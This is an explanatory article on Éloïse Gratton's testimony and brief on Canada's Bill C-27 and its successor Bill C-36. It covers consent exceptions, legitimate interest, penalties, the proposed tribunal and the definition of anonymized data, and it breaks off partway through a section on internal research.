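# Éloïse Gratton's analysis of Canada's Bill C-27: the Consumer Privacy Protection Act and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

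## Bill C-27, its course through Parliament, and Gratton's part in the debate

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that would have replaced the country's privacy law for business and created its first statute on artificial intelligence. It died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, while a House of Commons committee was still studying it. Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer who then led the national privacy practice of the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais (BLG), testified on the bill in October 2023. She supported the reform, and the changes she asked for would mostly have given organizations more freedom to use data. In June 2026 the government introduced a successor, Bill C-36, which revives the privacy reform but not the AI statute.

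### PIPEDA and the case for replacing it

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament adopted in 2000, governs how private organizations collect, use and disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. An organization generally needs the person's consent, express or implied, and may handle the information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Much of the law's content is in a schedule of ten principles, which come from a Canadian Standards Association code and do not read like ordinary legislation. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada oversees compliance as a kind of ombudsman, who investigates, advises and recommends but cannot issue binding orders or impose fines.

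By 2022, successive privacy commissioners and a parliamentary committee had been asking for a stronger privacy law for years. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) recount the history in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament background paper. The House committee on privacy and ethics recommended changes in 2018, some of them after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. The Privacy Commissioner wrote in his 2019–2020 annual report that the law was "simply not up to protecting our rights in a digital environment".

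Canada also faced pressure from Europe. In 2001 the European Commission recognized PIPEDA as adequate protection, which lets personal data move from the EU to Canada without extra contractual guarantees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, calls for a reassessment every four years, and the Commission had not yet carried one out when the bill was introduced. A Canadian law that lagged too far behind the GDPR would have put the adequacy status at risk.

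Some practitioners doubted that PIPEDA had failed. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer at McInnes Cooper who testified alongside Gratton, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the act "works pretty well as it is" and that commissioners had never fully used the powers they already had (*Evidence*, 2023). He accepted, though, that a consensus was forming around binding orders and penalties.

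### Three statutes in one bill

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have repealed PIPEDA's privacy part and rewritten its principles as ordinary legal provisions. Consent remained the basic rule, but the drafters added exceptions, including one for an organization's "legitimate interest" and another for sharing data for socially beneficial purposes. According to Charland and colleagues, the new rights would have let individuals ask an organization to erase their data and to explain decisions an automated system had made about them. Individuals could also have had their data moved between two organizations, but only if both belonged to a common "data mobility framework".

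A second statute, the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act, would have set up a tribunal to review the Commissioner's decisions about the companies he investigated. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. It would also have let a minister order people to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

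### From tabling to prorogation

C-27 was the government's second attempt to pass the CPPA and the tribunal act. It had introduced the first, Bill C-11, on November 17, 2020. C-11 contained earlier versions of both acts but no AI statute, and it died in August 2021 when Parliament dissolved for an election. Daniel Therrien, Privacy Commissioner from 2014 to 2022, later called C-11 a step backwards and C-27 a step forward, since the government had adopted a good number of his recommendations in between.

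François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled C-27 on June 16, 2022, though one BLG bulletin gives June 15. The bill spent ten months at second reading, the stage at which the House debates a bill's principle. BLG's January 2023 article *Consumer Privacy Protection Act (Canada's Bill C-27)* reports a proposal during that debate to vote on AIDA separately from the privacy parts. On April 24, 2023, the House sent the whole bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), according to the committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023).

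That autumn Champagne proposed amendments to his own bill. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins counted eight and took them as an admission that the bill was broken. Some concerned AIDA. The most important privacy amendment would have recognized privacy as a fundamental right in both the preamble and section 5, the CPPA's statement of purpose. The tabled bill referred to "privacy interests" in a preamble that would not have appeared in the CPPA once it became law.

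Therrien thought this good but insufficient because of two other provisions. Section 12 set out how to judge whether an organization's purposes were appropriate. It referred to "business needs" and treated loss of privacy as something to mitigate where a company could do so at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. A regulator or court deciding a case would work through section 12, so a right that appeared only in section 5 might change little. Section 94 listed the violations that could lead to a penalty, and breaches of the appropriate-purposes rule were not among them. Therrien told INDU that without a sanction, recognition of the right would be a "pious wish". He wanted every violation of the CPPA to carry a possible penalty.

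Champagne's other privacy amendments concerned children. The tabled bill classed minors' information as sensitive but set no age of majority, so the age would have depended on provincial law, which sets it at 18 or 19. Fraser wanted a single national age. Therrien preferred to write "the best interest of the child" into section 12, because he feared the minister's wording was too limiting. Gratton thought the bill could give more detail on the kind of consent suited to each age, but warned that Québec's choice of 14 as the age of consent had caused companies many operational problems.

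INDU moved on to clause-by-clause study in 2024, in which members vote on each provision and amendment. It had not finished when prorogation formally ended the session on January 6, 2025. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) gives that date for the death of the bill and the end of the committee's study. The full House never voted on the minister's amendments or the witnesses' proposals, and PIPEDA stayed in force.

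### Gratton, her brief and her colleagues' articles

Gratton had practised privacy law for more than two decades when she appeared by video at INDU's meeting 91, on October 24, 2023. She told the committee at the outset that she advises large national companies, many of which also operate abroad, and said she was appearing as an individual. She had taught at the Université de Montréal, where the committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, was briefly her student.

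Privacy law had long relied on "notice and choice," in which a company discloses what it will do with data and the individual agrees or declines. Gratton had written that this was no longer realistic because nobody can absorb the volume of information involved, an argument a Liberal MP read back to her at the hearing. She told INDU that the law should therefore require consent less often and protect people by other means, such as documented risk assessments backed by penalties. By that reasoning, the CPPA's consent exceptions were a step in the right direction.

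Gratton asked for four changes in her five-minute statement, which she published on her website as *My Appearance to discuss Bill C-27* (Gratton, 2023). She wanted a broader legitimate interest exception, a reasonableness test in the definition of anonymized data, wider sharing of de-identified data for socially beneficial purposes, and wider sharing of such data for research. Her written brief, co-authored with Andy Nagy and Simon Du Perron of BLG, gave more detail on these changes.

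Pressed on whether her proposals favoured innovation over privacy, Gratton answered that three of her four points would bring the bill closer to the laws of Europe or Québec, which she described as more stringent. Those laws are generally stricter, but they are more permissive on the points she chose. By her own account, the CPPA's legitimate interest exception was narrower than the GDPR's, and its anonymization standard was stricter than either Europe's or Québec's. The harmonization she proposed would therefore loosen the bill. She did not think Canada needed to go further than Europe anywhere, and she advised against copying the cookie banners that resulted from European rules, because people simply click through them.

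BLG published several analyses of C-27, not all of them by Gratton. The January 2023 article on the CPPA is credited to Du Perron, Daniel-Nicolas El Khoury, Marc Vani and Nagy, who present it as an overview of concerns raised by organizations and industry stakeholders. The firm's June 2022 bulletin on AIDA does not list Gratton in its byline either.

Two of the four people who wrote the BLG article also worked on Gratton's brief, and parts of her testimony match the article almost word for word. Both include the claims that limiting the socially beneficial exception to public bodies "severely restricts its utility" and that the anonymization standard "may be impossible to meet in practice". Several points that Gratton made in a personal capacity had appeared nine months earlier as industry feedback. This overlap doesn't make them wrong, but her agreement with the article should not count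 as independent support for it.

In May 2024 Gratton left BLG for Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt. Adam Kardash, who chairs Osler's national privacy practice, had appeared with her on a panel at meeting 91, where they disagreed about the tribunal.

### Penalties and the tribunal

The CPPA had two levels of financial sanction. The Commissioner could have recommended that the tribunal impose an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of the organization's gross global revenue, whichever was higher. An organization convicted of one of the most serious contraventions, or of obstructing the Commissioner, could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of that revenue, again whichever was higher. For a company with C$10 billion in revenue, the maximums would have been C$300 million and C$500 million.

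The BLG article recommended that Parliament lower both ceilings to match those in Law 25, Québec's reform of its private-sector privacy law. It noted that Law 25 and the GDPR both cap penalties for some similar violations at 2% and have a top rate of 4%, although Law 25 doubles its fines for repeat offences. The article also called for a clear transition period, since C-27 set none. It estimated that an organization might need 24 to 36 months to map its data, rewrite its policies and renegotiate contracts with suppliers.

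Gratton, by contrast, told INDU that the penalties were "in line with what we see in Europe" and gave companies an incentive to comply. She did not ask for lower ones in her testimony. Her comparison is roughly accurate, though her colleagues were more exact about the percentages, since the CPPA's 3% and 5% are higher than the GDPR's 2% and 4%. But the CPPA's 5% fine required a prosecution. Without one, the Canadian tribunal could have imposed at most 3%, which is less than the GDPR's 4% maximum for administrative fines.

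There was more disagreement over who should impose the penalties. When the New Democrat MP Brian Masse asked each witness about the tribunal, Gratton raised two concerns. Companies can now ask the Commissioner's office for its view of a new business model, and investigations tend to proceed as a conversation. She worried that a tribunal might damage that relationship. She also thought it would add risk for businesses because so much of privacy law is deliberately flexible. Whether consent may be implied, for example, depends on what a person would reasonably expect, and whether security is adequate depends on context.

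The first worry seems to apply at least as much to the penalties as to the tribunal. A company that fears a fine has reason to be guarded with a regulator that can only recommend fines, and it might be even more guarded with one that can impose them directly.

Therrien opposed the tribunal for the opposite reason. He thought it would weaken enforcement. He knew of no other privacy regime with such a body. Elsewhere the data protection authority itself issues orders and sets fines, subject to review by the courts. In a joint investigation with Québec, for example, the provincial regulator's decision would take effect while the federal decision still needed the tribunal's approval, and Canadians outside Québec would get their remedy later. He also argued that one office can both investigate and judge, as many administrative bodies do, provided that it keeps the two functions separate internally.

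Kardash fully supported the tribunal. He argued that because penalties could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, procedural fairness required a further step before anyone imposed them. Fraser agreed about fairness but was less attached to the tribunal. He saw a conflict in a Commissioner who acts as advocate, educator, police, judge and executioner, and he wanted an independent decision-maker. He would have been just as satisfied with the Federal Court, and he feared that setting up a new body would delay the law by years. He answered Therrien's point about precedent by citing Canada's human rights and competition regimes, which each pair a commission or commissioner with a separate tribunal. They can both be right, since Therrien was speaking of privacy regulators and Fraser was citing Canadian regulators in other fields. Fraser also suggested a compromise in which only penalties above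 some threshold would go to an independent body. That would have met much of the fairness objection while letting most cases move at the speed Therrien wanted.

### Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts the bill as the third attempt at reform in six years. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy part. In a note on her website, *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*, Gratton (2026) describes the new act as "substantially similar" to the CPPA apart from several updates, and refers readers to a detailed comparison by Osler's privacy team. BLG's *Canada’s Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) says the maximum penalties and fines are the same as in C-27.

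Unlike C-27, Bill C-36 has no tribunal and no counterpart to AIDA, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* points out. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada would issue orders and impose penalties. Therrien had argued for a single body that both investigates and decides. The bill would create one, but not the one he had in mind, because the Privacy Commissioner would lose responsibility for the private sector. Philippe Dufresne, Therrien's successor, noted the transfer without objecting to it in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026). He welcomed the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and its explicit reference to the best interests of children.

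Others have been more critical. *Episode 275* of Law Bytes, the law professor Michael Geist's podcast, reports widespread concern among Canadian privacy experts about taking enforcement away from the Commissioner. The guest on the July 2026 episode was David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia. Gratton's 2023 concern about the relationship between companies and the Commissioner's office applies more strongly here, since companies would have to build that relationship again with a new institution.

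Bill C-36 had not become law by early December 2026. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed it at second reading in July, before any debate. In late October, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, listed privacy reform among the digital bills under debate. Its companion, Bill C-34 on social media, which would create the Digital Safety Commission, had moved further. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) describes testifying on it before the Canadian Heritage committee on December 1.

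## Collecting and using personal data without consent

Gratton's case for relaxing the CPPA's consent rules begins with the age of the idea behind them. In *C-27*, their brief to INDU, Gratton, Nagy and Du Perron trace that idea to the early 1970s, when computerized databases had begun to let organizations exchange information about people without their knowledge. The response was to give individuals control over their own information, which privacy laws still aim to do through notice and choice.

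Gratton told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that this idea predates the internet. Companies now share data with many partners, and to disclose everything they write policies so long and complex that people don't take the time to read them. She warned against cookie banners and said Europeans were already reassessing them through an initiative called the cookie pledge.

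Therrien accepted much of this. He thought it unrealistic to expect citizens to consent to every use of their data, although he saw value in letting people control their information where possible. He and Gratton differed mainly over what should protect people when their data is used without consent.

### Consent and implied consent

Section 15 of the CPPA kept consent as the default. An organization needed valid consent at or before collection, and again before it used the information for a new purpose. Consent was valid only if the organization had first explained in plain language its purposes, how it would handle the information, the foreseeable consequences, the type of information, and who else might receive it. Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) presents the text of both bills alongside PIPEDA's.

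Under PIPEDA, the test is instead whether the person can be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. Therrien wanted to keep that wording. The CPPA did require a notice that its intended readers could reasonably understand, but people may not read even a clear notice, which is the weakness Gratton had described. In her brief, she proposed no change to this part of the bill.

Consent also had to be express, unless the person's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the information made implied consent appropriate. Perkins told INDU that he did not think implied consent was ever acceptable. Therrien replied that companies sometimes abuse it but that most privacy laws, if not all, allow it, because nobody can ask for explicit consent to everything. He preferred to tighten the rules on purposes so that only "specific and explicit" ones would be lawful. As drafted, the bill let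 companies define their purposes more or less as they pleased.

Section 15(6) barred organizations from relying on implied consent for the activities covered by section 18, which contained the new exceptions for business. Perkins misread the two sections together as allowing implied consent for a wide range of business uses. His underlying worry still applies, though, because section 18 let organizations carry out those activities without consent.

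BLG's January 2023 article on industry concerns objected to section 15(6) for a different reason. Companies often rely on implied consent today for uses in which they would also have a legitimate interest. The CPPA would have required them to carry out and document an assessment for those uses. The article argued that they should be able to keep using implied consent, perhaps with an additional notice, and skip the assessment. This fits poorly with Gratton's own argument, which relied on documented assessments to make up for fewer requests for consent. Any additional notice would also be one more that customers would probably ignore.

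### Business activities and legitimate interest

One of the exceptions in section 18 let an organization collect or use personal information without a person's knowledge or consent where this was necessary to provide a product or service the person had requested, to secure the organization's own information, systems or networks, or to keep its products and services safe. The government could add other business activities by regulation. The exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and if its purpose was not to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. Kardash told INDU that these uses were not particularly controversial.

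The legitimate interest exception, in section 18(3), could apply to any activity, listed or not, that met the same two conditions, provided the organization's interest outweighed "any potential adverse effect" on the individual. Before starting, the organization had to identify likely adverse effects and take reasonable measures to prevent or reduce them. It had to record this assessment and give the Commissioner a copy on request. Section 12 also required the purpose to be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

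Perkins said section 18 would let a business use people's data "basically however it wants, even if it harms the individual". The "however it wants" part is wrong, because section 18 sets conditions. The part about harm is right in a limited sense, because a company could go ahead with a use that had some adverse effect if the company itself judged that its interest outweighed that effect.

Outsiders would also have had trouble checking a company's assessment. Therrien pointed out that people rarely know how companies use their data and so cannot complain about violations. He wanted the Commissioner to be able to audit companies without first suspecting a violation. Gratton relied on documentation and the threat of penalties, but an assessment that the Commissioner sees only on request does little to deter violations unless something prompts the Commissioner to ask for it.

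Therrien did not oppose the legitimate interest exception itself. It comes from European law, which he called the international gold standard, and he thought the exception was consistent with a fundamental right to privacy. But his acceptance depended on the rest of the statute, including the changes he wanted to the rules on appropriate purposes and penalties. He answered "Yes, we have a problem" when Perkins asked about the bill without those changes.

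### The comparison with the GDPR

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows an organization to process personal data when necessary for its legitimate interests or those of a third party, unless the individual's interests or fundamental rights and freedoms override them. Gratton and colleagues argued that the CPPA's version of this provision was narrower in legal status, balancing test and scope.

The CPPA made legitimate interest an exception to the consent rule, whereas in Europe it is a legal basis of the same rank as consent. Courts tend to interpret such exceptions narrowly, so a Canadian company would have been less confident than a European one that a judge would accept a borderline use.

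The balancing tests also differ. Under the GDPR, an organization may proceed unless the individual's interests outweigh its own. Under the CPPA, the organization's interest had to outweigh the effects on the individual, so it could not have proceeded if the two were equal. Its interest also had to outweigh any potential effect, however remote, although the assessment in section 18(4) covered only likely effects. The bill did not specify how an organization was to weigh effects it had no duty to identify.

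Gratton also objected to the requirement that a reasonable person would expect the use. Expectations depend on social norms, which may not exist yet for a new technology. The GDPR's recitals also refer to reasonable expectations, but as one factor in the balancing. The CPPA made them a separate condition, which would have been hardest to meet for the kind of innovation Gratton wanted to protect.

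Section 18 covered the collection and use of personal data but not its disclosure. The brief gives the example of a company that analyses how customers use its service in order to improve it. The legitimate interest exception would arguably allow this. But if the company sent the same data, for the same purpose, to a vendor that is also a business partner, that would be a disclosure, and the exception might not apply even if a contract strictly limited what the vendor could do.

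The vendor's role as a partner matters because section 19 already let companies transfer data without consent to service providers acting on their behalf. The brief's example is therefore better than the one in BLG's earlier article, where the vendor simply provided services for the company and section 19 would probably have covered the transfer. Payment processors and delivery companies raise the same problem when they make their own decisions about the data. A shop could have used a customer's address without consent to prepare an order, but would have needed consent to give the address to an independent courier.

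Gratton and her co-authors made two recommendations on legitimate interest:

- **Recommendation 1:** Parliament should either make legitimate interest a standalone legal basis or bring the exception closer to the GDPR. The second option would allow disclosures and change the balancing test, so that the organization's interest need only be one "not overridden by the fundamental rights and freedoms of the individual".
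- **Recommendation 2:** If Parliament did this, it should consider stronger oversight or security requirements. The brief suggests contracts that limit what third parties may do with the data, and a prior assessment of how an activity affects people's fundamental rights.

The case for covering disclosure is strong, because the risk to the customer depends more on what the vendor does with the data than on its legal status. The proposed balancing test is harder to defend as harmonization with the GDPR, which protects the individual's "interests" as well as fundamental rights and freedoms. The recommended wording leaves out interests, so an interest that falls short of a fundamental right would count in Europe but might not have counted in Canada.

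The GDPR also gives people a right to object, which the brief did not ask Parliament to adopt. Under Article 21, if a person objects to an organization's use of their data on the basis of legitimate interest, the organization must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the data is used for direct marketing, it must always stop. The CPPA let people withdraw consent, but this did not help them when an organization had never sought their consent.

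BLG's article also objected that the ban on influencing "behaviour or decisions", read strictly, could have excluded most marketing from the exception, however harmless the data. The GDPR accepts direct marketing as a legitimate interest in some situations. BLG suggested limiting the ban to specific practices, such as behavioural advertising, or to those that go against people's reasonable expectations. BLG was right that the wording was broad, since nearly all advertising tries to influence a decision. But a company that couldn't use the exception could still have asked for consent, and the GDPR's more permissive rule comes with the absolute right to object.

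### Personal data on the public web

Gratton overstated the point when she told INDU that the bill offered "no exception, nor any significant flexibility" for personal information collected from public sources on the internet. Section 51 allowed organizations to collect, use and disclose publicly available information without consent if regulations specified it, as PIPEDA already does. The brief states more precisely that information is not exempt simply because it is public. The regulations under PIPEDA cover a few categories, such as telephone directories, public registries, court records and publications like newspapers, each with its own limits.

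Gratton was concerned for legitimate organizations whose new products need large volumes of data. Training AI models is the obvious example, though she did not mention it at this point. A developer that gathers text and images from the web collects information about millions of people it has no relationship with, and it cannot realistically ask them all for consent.

A developer collecting personal data from the web might have tried to rely on the legitimate interest exception, since section 18(3) did not exclude such data. Section 52 did prevent organizations from using the exception to harvest email addresses with software designed for that purpose. The main obstacle would have been showing that a reasonable person would expect the collection.

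Therrien said he was glad that C-27 left the rule unchanged. When the Bloc Québécois MP Sébastien Lemire asked him whether a photo posted on Facebook becomes public, he answered that the law still treats it as personal information, which companies may use only as the law allows.

On this point, the brief cites *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), which shows what the rule can prevent. A website run from Romania had republished Canadian court and tribunal decisions, made them searchable by name through search engines, and charged people for prompt removal. Although the decisions were already public, the Federal Court held that the exemption for court records did not apply, because the site's purpose was not directly related to the reason the records were public.

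Canadian authorities took a similar approach to Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition service. In 2021 the federal Privacy Commissioner and his counterparts in Québec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview needed consent because the exemption did not extend to social media. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the provincial commissioner's order in December 2024.

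An Alberta ruling in May 2025 gave Gratton's position some support. The Court of King's Bench held that Alberta's consent requirement, combined with its narrow definition of publicly available information, unjustifiably limited freedom of expression, partly because the rule also applied to ordinary search engines. The decision concerned provincial law, but the federal regulations contain a similar list of what counts as publicly available, so the ruling suggests a constitutional argument that Gratton had not made in 2023.

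Closer alignment with the GDPR would have helped Canadian AI developers only to a degree, because they would still have had to justify using personal data they took from the web. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training a model on personal data, but this must be assessed case by case. The developer must show that it needs the data and that people's interests and rights do not override its own interest. The Board added that people do not necessarily expect their data to be used this way just because it is public.

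### Minors

Children are the least likely to read or understand a privacy notice. The Conservative MP Brad Vis told INDU that he worried about where his son's information went when the boy clicked on things on an iPad. The CPPA classed children's information as sensitive, which would have made it harder for companies to justify relying on implied consent.

In its article, BLG warned that organizations might therefore need express consent whenever they handled a minor's data. Many do not know their users' ages, and finding out could mean collecting still more sensitive information. BLG proposed applying the stricter rule only when an organization knows, or ought to know, that it is dealing with minors. Fraser similarly said at the hearing that a general business, such as a car dealership, should be able to presume its customers are adults, because the law might otherwise lead to mandatory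 age verification. He also wanted the law to presume that children under 13 cannot make their own privacy decisions.

Gratton's objection to Québec's age of consent of 14 was also practical, but she did not tell the committee what the operational problems were. Presumably a company has to learn which users are under 14 before it can ask a parent. None of these proposals dealt with the exceptions in section 18, which applied to minors as well as adults. A company that met the conditions would not have needed consent from the child or the parent.

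### The same rules in Bill C-36

Bill C-36, which has not yet passed, keeps the CPPA's consent rules with few changes. It also keeps many exceptions to consent. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, lists 16 kinds besides legitimate interest.

The largest change is that the legitimate interest exception now covers disclosure, as Gratton had asked. The company in her example could send usage data to its business partner if it met the other conditions. The exception for listed business activities still excludes disclosure, so a shop that relied on legitimate interest to give an address to an independent courier would have to do an assessment first.

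The balancing test has moved partway towards her position. An organization must now weigh its interest against "any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect" rather than any potential one. In a June 2026 guide, Gratton and her colleagues at Osler suggest that this may give organizations somewhat more flexibility. But the interest must still outweigh the effect, and legitimate interest remains an exception to consent. The ban on influencing behaviour also remains, without the narrower wording that BLG's article proposed.

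The safeguards are also stronger, in line with Recommendation 2. An organization must describe its legitimate interest in writing and carry out a privacy impact assessment that meets requirements set by regulation. Fraser, another witness, had also asked for an exception closer to the European model, so the changes cannot be credited to Gratton's brief alone.

Bill C-27 did not directly give Gratton any change she wanted on public web data. Its section 50 repeats section 51 of the earlier bill, and the exemption from consent still depends on what the regulations specify.

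The bill meets some of Therrien's conditions. It recognizes privacy as a fundamental right, and an organization that collects or uses data for inappropriate purposes can now face a penalty. But section 12 keeps the references to business needs and comparable cost that he had criticized, and the government did not follow his recommendation to restore PIPEDA's wording on valid consent.

The bill sets a single national age of 18 for children and treats their information as sensitive. It does not expressly require parental consent, so it avoids an age threshold like Québec's. It does not adopt the test of actual or expected knowledge from BLG's article, but its definition of sensitive information refers to "the circumstances", which may leave companies some room to argue that they had no reason to know a user was a child.

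## Anonymized and de-identified data

An organization without consent or an applicable business exception under the CPPA might still have been able to use personal data by altering it first. The bill recognized two degrees of alteration. De-identifying data meant changing it so that it no longer directly identified anyone, "though a risk of the individual being identified remains". A clinic that deletes names and health card numbers from its records but keeps birth dates and postal codes has de-identified them. Anonymizing data meant changing it so that it could not identify anyone directly or indirectly.

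The act did not cover anonymized data, so a company could have kept it indefinitely, sold it or shared it without consent, although AIDA set some separate duties for such data. The act did cover de-identified data, but accounts differ on how fully. *Expanding the scope of privacy legislation under the Consumer Privacy Protection Act*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that only some of the act's requirements applied to it. Kardash told INDU that all of the act's protections applied.

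Countries use these terms differently, which makes their laws harder to compare. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *INDU Appearance on Bill C-27* (2023) explains that the CPPA's de-identified data is close to what the GDPR calls pseudonymized data. American health privacy law uses "de-identification" for something nearer to anonymization.

### The definition of "anonymize"

Under section 2(1), an organization anonymized data only if it modified the data "irreversibly and permanently" and followed "generally accepted best practices". It also had to ensure that "no individual can be identified", directly or indirectly, "by any means". Gratton called this an absolute standard because of the phrases "no individual can be identified" and "by any means". They make no exception for identification that is unlikely, costly or difficult. Data was not anonymized if a well-funded laboratory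 could identify one person from it after a year's work.

Existing law is less strict. Under PIPEDA, data counts as personal if there is a "serious possibility" of linking it to someone, so data can be non-personal even if some risk of linking remains, according to Fasken's *De-identification of personal information under the proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2021). Bill C-11, the 2020 predecessor to C-27, did not define "anonymize", but its definition of "de-identify" referred to "reasonably foreseeable circumstances", as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Bill C-11 and exceptions to consent for de-identified personal information* shows. The drafters of C-27 dropped that qualification.

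A company whose data failed the new definition of anonymization might also have argued that the data was no longer about an "identifiable" individual, the term that set the scope of both PIPEDA and the CPPA. The Conservative MP Ryan Williams raised the case of Telus, which had supplied location data from mobile phones to the Public Health Agency of Canada during the pandemic. Kardash, who had acted in the investigation that followed, replied that the Privacy Commissioner's office had found nothing identifiable in what the agency received, so the consent rules did not apply. But PIPEDA has no strict definition of anonymization, whereas under the CPPA a court could have read "identifiable" alongside one. The argument would therefore not have given organizations the "legal certainty" Gratton wanted for them.

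Gratton and colleagues compared the definition with four others. The table paraphrases them, using the English text of Law 25 reproduced in Aetion's *Exploring the Concept of Identifiability in Canada's Proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2022).

| Law or guidance | When data counts as anonymized |
|---|---|
| CPPA as tabled | Nobody is identifiable "by any means" |
| Law 25 | It is "at all times, reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances" that the data irreversibly identifies nobody |
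| GDPR, recital 26 | Nobody is identifiable by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology required |
| UK regulator's guidance | A "motivated intruder" could not identify anyone. This person is competent and can search the internet, libraries and public documents, but has no hacking skills or special equipment and does not break the law |
| Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act | Identifying details are gone, and it is not reasonably foreseeable that someone could use the rest to identify a patient |

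All four alternatives consider what someone might realistically do with the data, but they differ in legal weight. The GDPR recital only guides interpretation of the regulation, and the motivated intruder test comes from a regulator's code of practice, while Québec and Ontario put the qualification in their statutes. Kardash said his organization had found at least 12 statutes with similar wording.

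Québec's legislators had considered the same problem in March 2021. Their bill originally required anonymization to be irreversible, without qualification, and the brief quotes the committee debate in which they changed that requirement. Éric Caire, the minister responsible, said the original text was almost impossible to meet and led to a world that "n'est pas réaliste" (is not realistic). A government lawyer reported that experts considered irreversibility somewhat utopian. Caire explained that an organization would comply with the amended text if it truly used every means to make anonymization irreversible.

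The debate is good evidence of why Québec added the words. But Caire's explanation makes the test about effort rather than results, which goes further than the enacted text. Under that text, the test is still whether the data can be expected to identify nobody, however hard the organization tried.

- **Recommendation 5:** Parliament should consider adding a reasonableness standard to the definition. The brief suggests requiring that it be "at all times reasonable to expect in the circumstances" that nobody is identifiable. It keeps the rest of the definition, including best practices.

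### Measuring the risk

Khaled El Emam, who holds a Canada Research Chair in medical AI at the University of Ottawa, made the technical case for this change. He appeared with Kardash for the Canadian Anonymization Network (CANON), a not-for-profit whose members are large data holders in the public, private and health sectors. El Emam told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that anonymization is a risk management process, a principle he said is also in an ISO standard. Good practice combines changes to the data with controls on who may use it and how. It can make the risk of re-identification very small but cannot eliminate it.

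He added that organizations such as Health Canada have defined "very small" precisely. The department's guidance on publishing clinical information uses a threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11.

Suppose a pharmacy chain removes the names from 22,000 customer records and groups ages and postal codes so that every customer looks the same as 19 others. Someone who knows a neighbour's age and address, and that the neighbour is in the data, can narrow the search to 20 records. A guess then has a 1 in 20 (0.05) chance of being right, which is within Health Canada's threshold. If contracts and access controls limit the chance of an attempt to 1 in 10, the combined risk falls to 0.005.

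On a literal reading of the CPPA, the chain's data would not be anonymized at either figure, because the definition counted any risk of identification, however small. Under Gratton's wording, the chain could argue that it was reasonable to expect no identification, and the controls would strengthen its case. It might still lose, because a regulator might doubt that nobody is identifiable in the dataset. Someone who guessed once for each customer would be right about 1,100 times on average, though they would not know which guesses were correct. Her wording would have made the definition possible to meet, but it would not have settled how much risk is acceptable.

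The claim that zero risk is unattainable seems sound. Gratton and colleagues cite a 2019 article in *Nature Communications* by Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The article supports her view that perfect anonymization is unrealistic, but it also gives reason for caution, because it suggests that many datasets described as anonymous are not. The brief's other technical references include El Emam's own work, and it refers readers to CANON's submission, so the brief and that submission should not count as independent support for each other.

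### Whether "best practices" already softened the text

The wording of the definition supports Gratton's view that it set an absolute standard. An organization had to follow "generally accepted best practices" "to ensure" that nobody was identifiable, so following them was not enough if someone could still be identified. One reply is that the standard was never absolute, because experts accept that best practices leave some risk. Gratton anticipates this in her brief and says an express standard would avoid conflicting interpretations. A court might have read the requirement less strictly to keep the provision workable, but a company could hardly have relied on that when making plans.

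Government officials saw the phrase as an additional requirement. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Mark Schaan of the Department of Industry told INDU in April 2024 that without it the definition had "nothing but a goal", and companies could choose their own techniques. His colleague Samir Chhabra added that techniques weaken as computers and algorithms improve. He thought a duty to follow best practices would oblige companies to keep reviewing old datasets.

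The Privacy Commissioner's office wanted the reference to best practices removed. Opposition MPs worried that nobody had defined the term. The Bloc Québécois MP Jean-Denis Garon called CANON a lobby group and feared that industry would set its own standards, according to openparliament.ca. He pointed out that Law 25 also refers to best practices, but requires companies to follow criteria set by government regulation as well.

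The Commissioner's office made a similar objection to Gratton's proposal. It described the CPPA's standard as "(almost) absolute" but opposed replacing only that standard with Québec's test, because other parts of Québec's regime are stricter. Law 25 lets an organization anonymize data instead of destroying it once the original purpose has been achieved, but only for "serious and legitimate purposes". The CPPA had no such limits, so adopting the reasonableness test alone would have given companies Québec's flexibility without its restrictions. Gratton does not address this objection in her brief.

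### Internal research and data pooling

Section 21 let an organization use de-identified data without consent for "internal research, analysis and development". Bill C-11 had not mentioned analysis. Gratton welcomed the addition, which she said matched Québec's law, but she objected to the word "internal".

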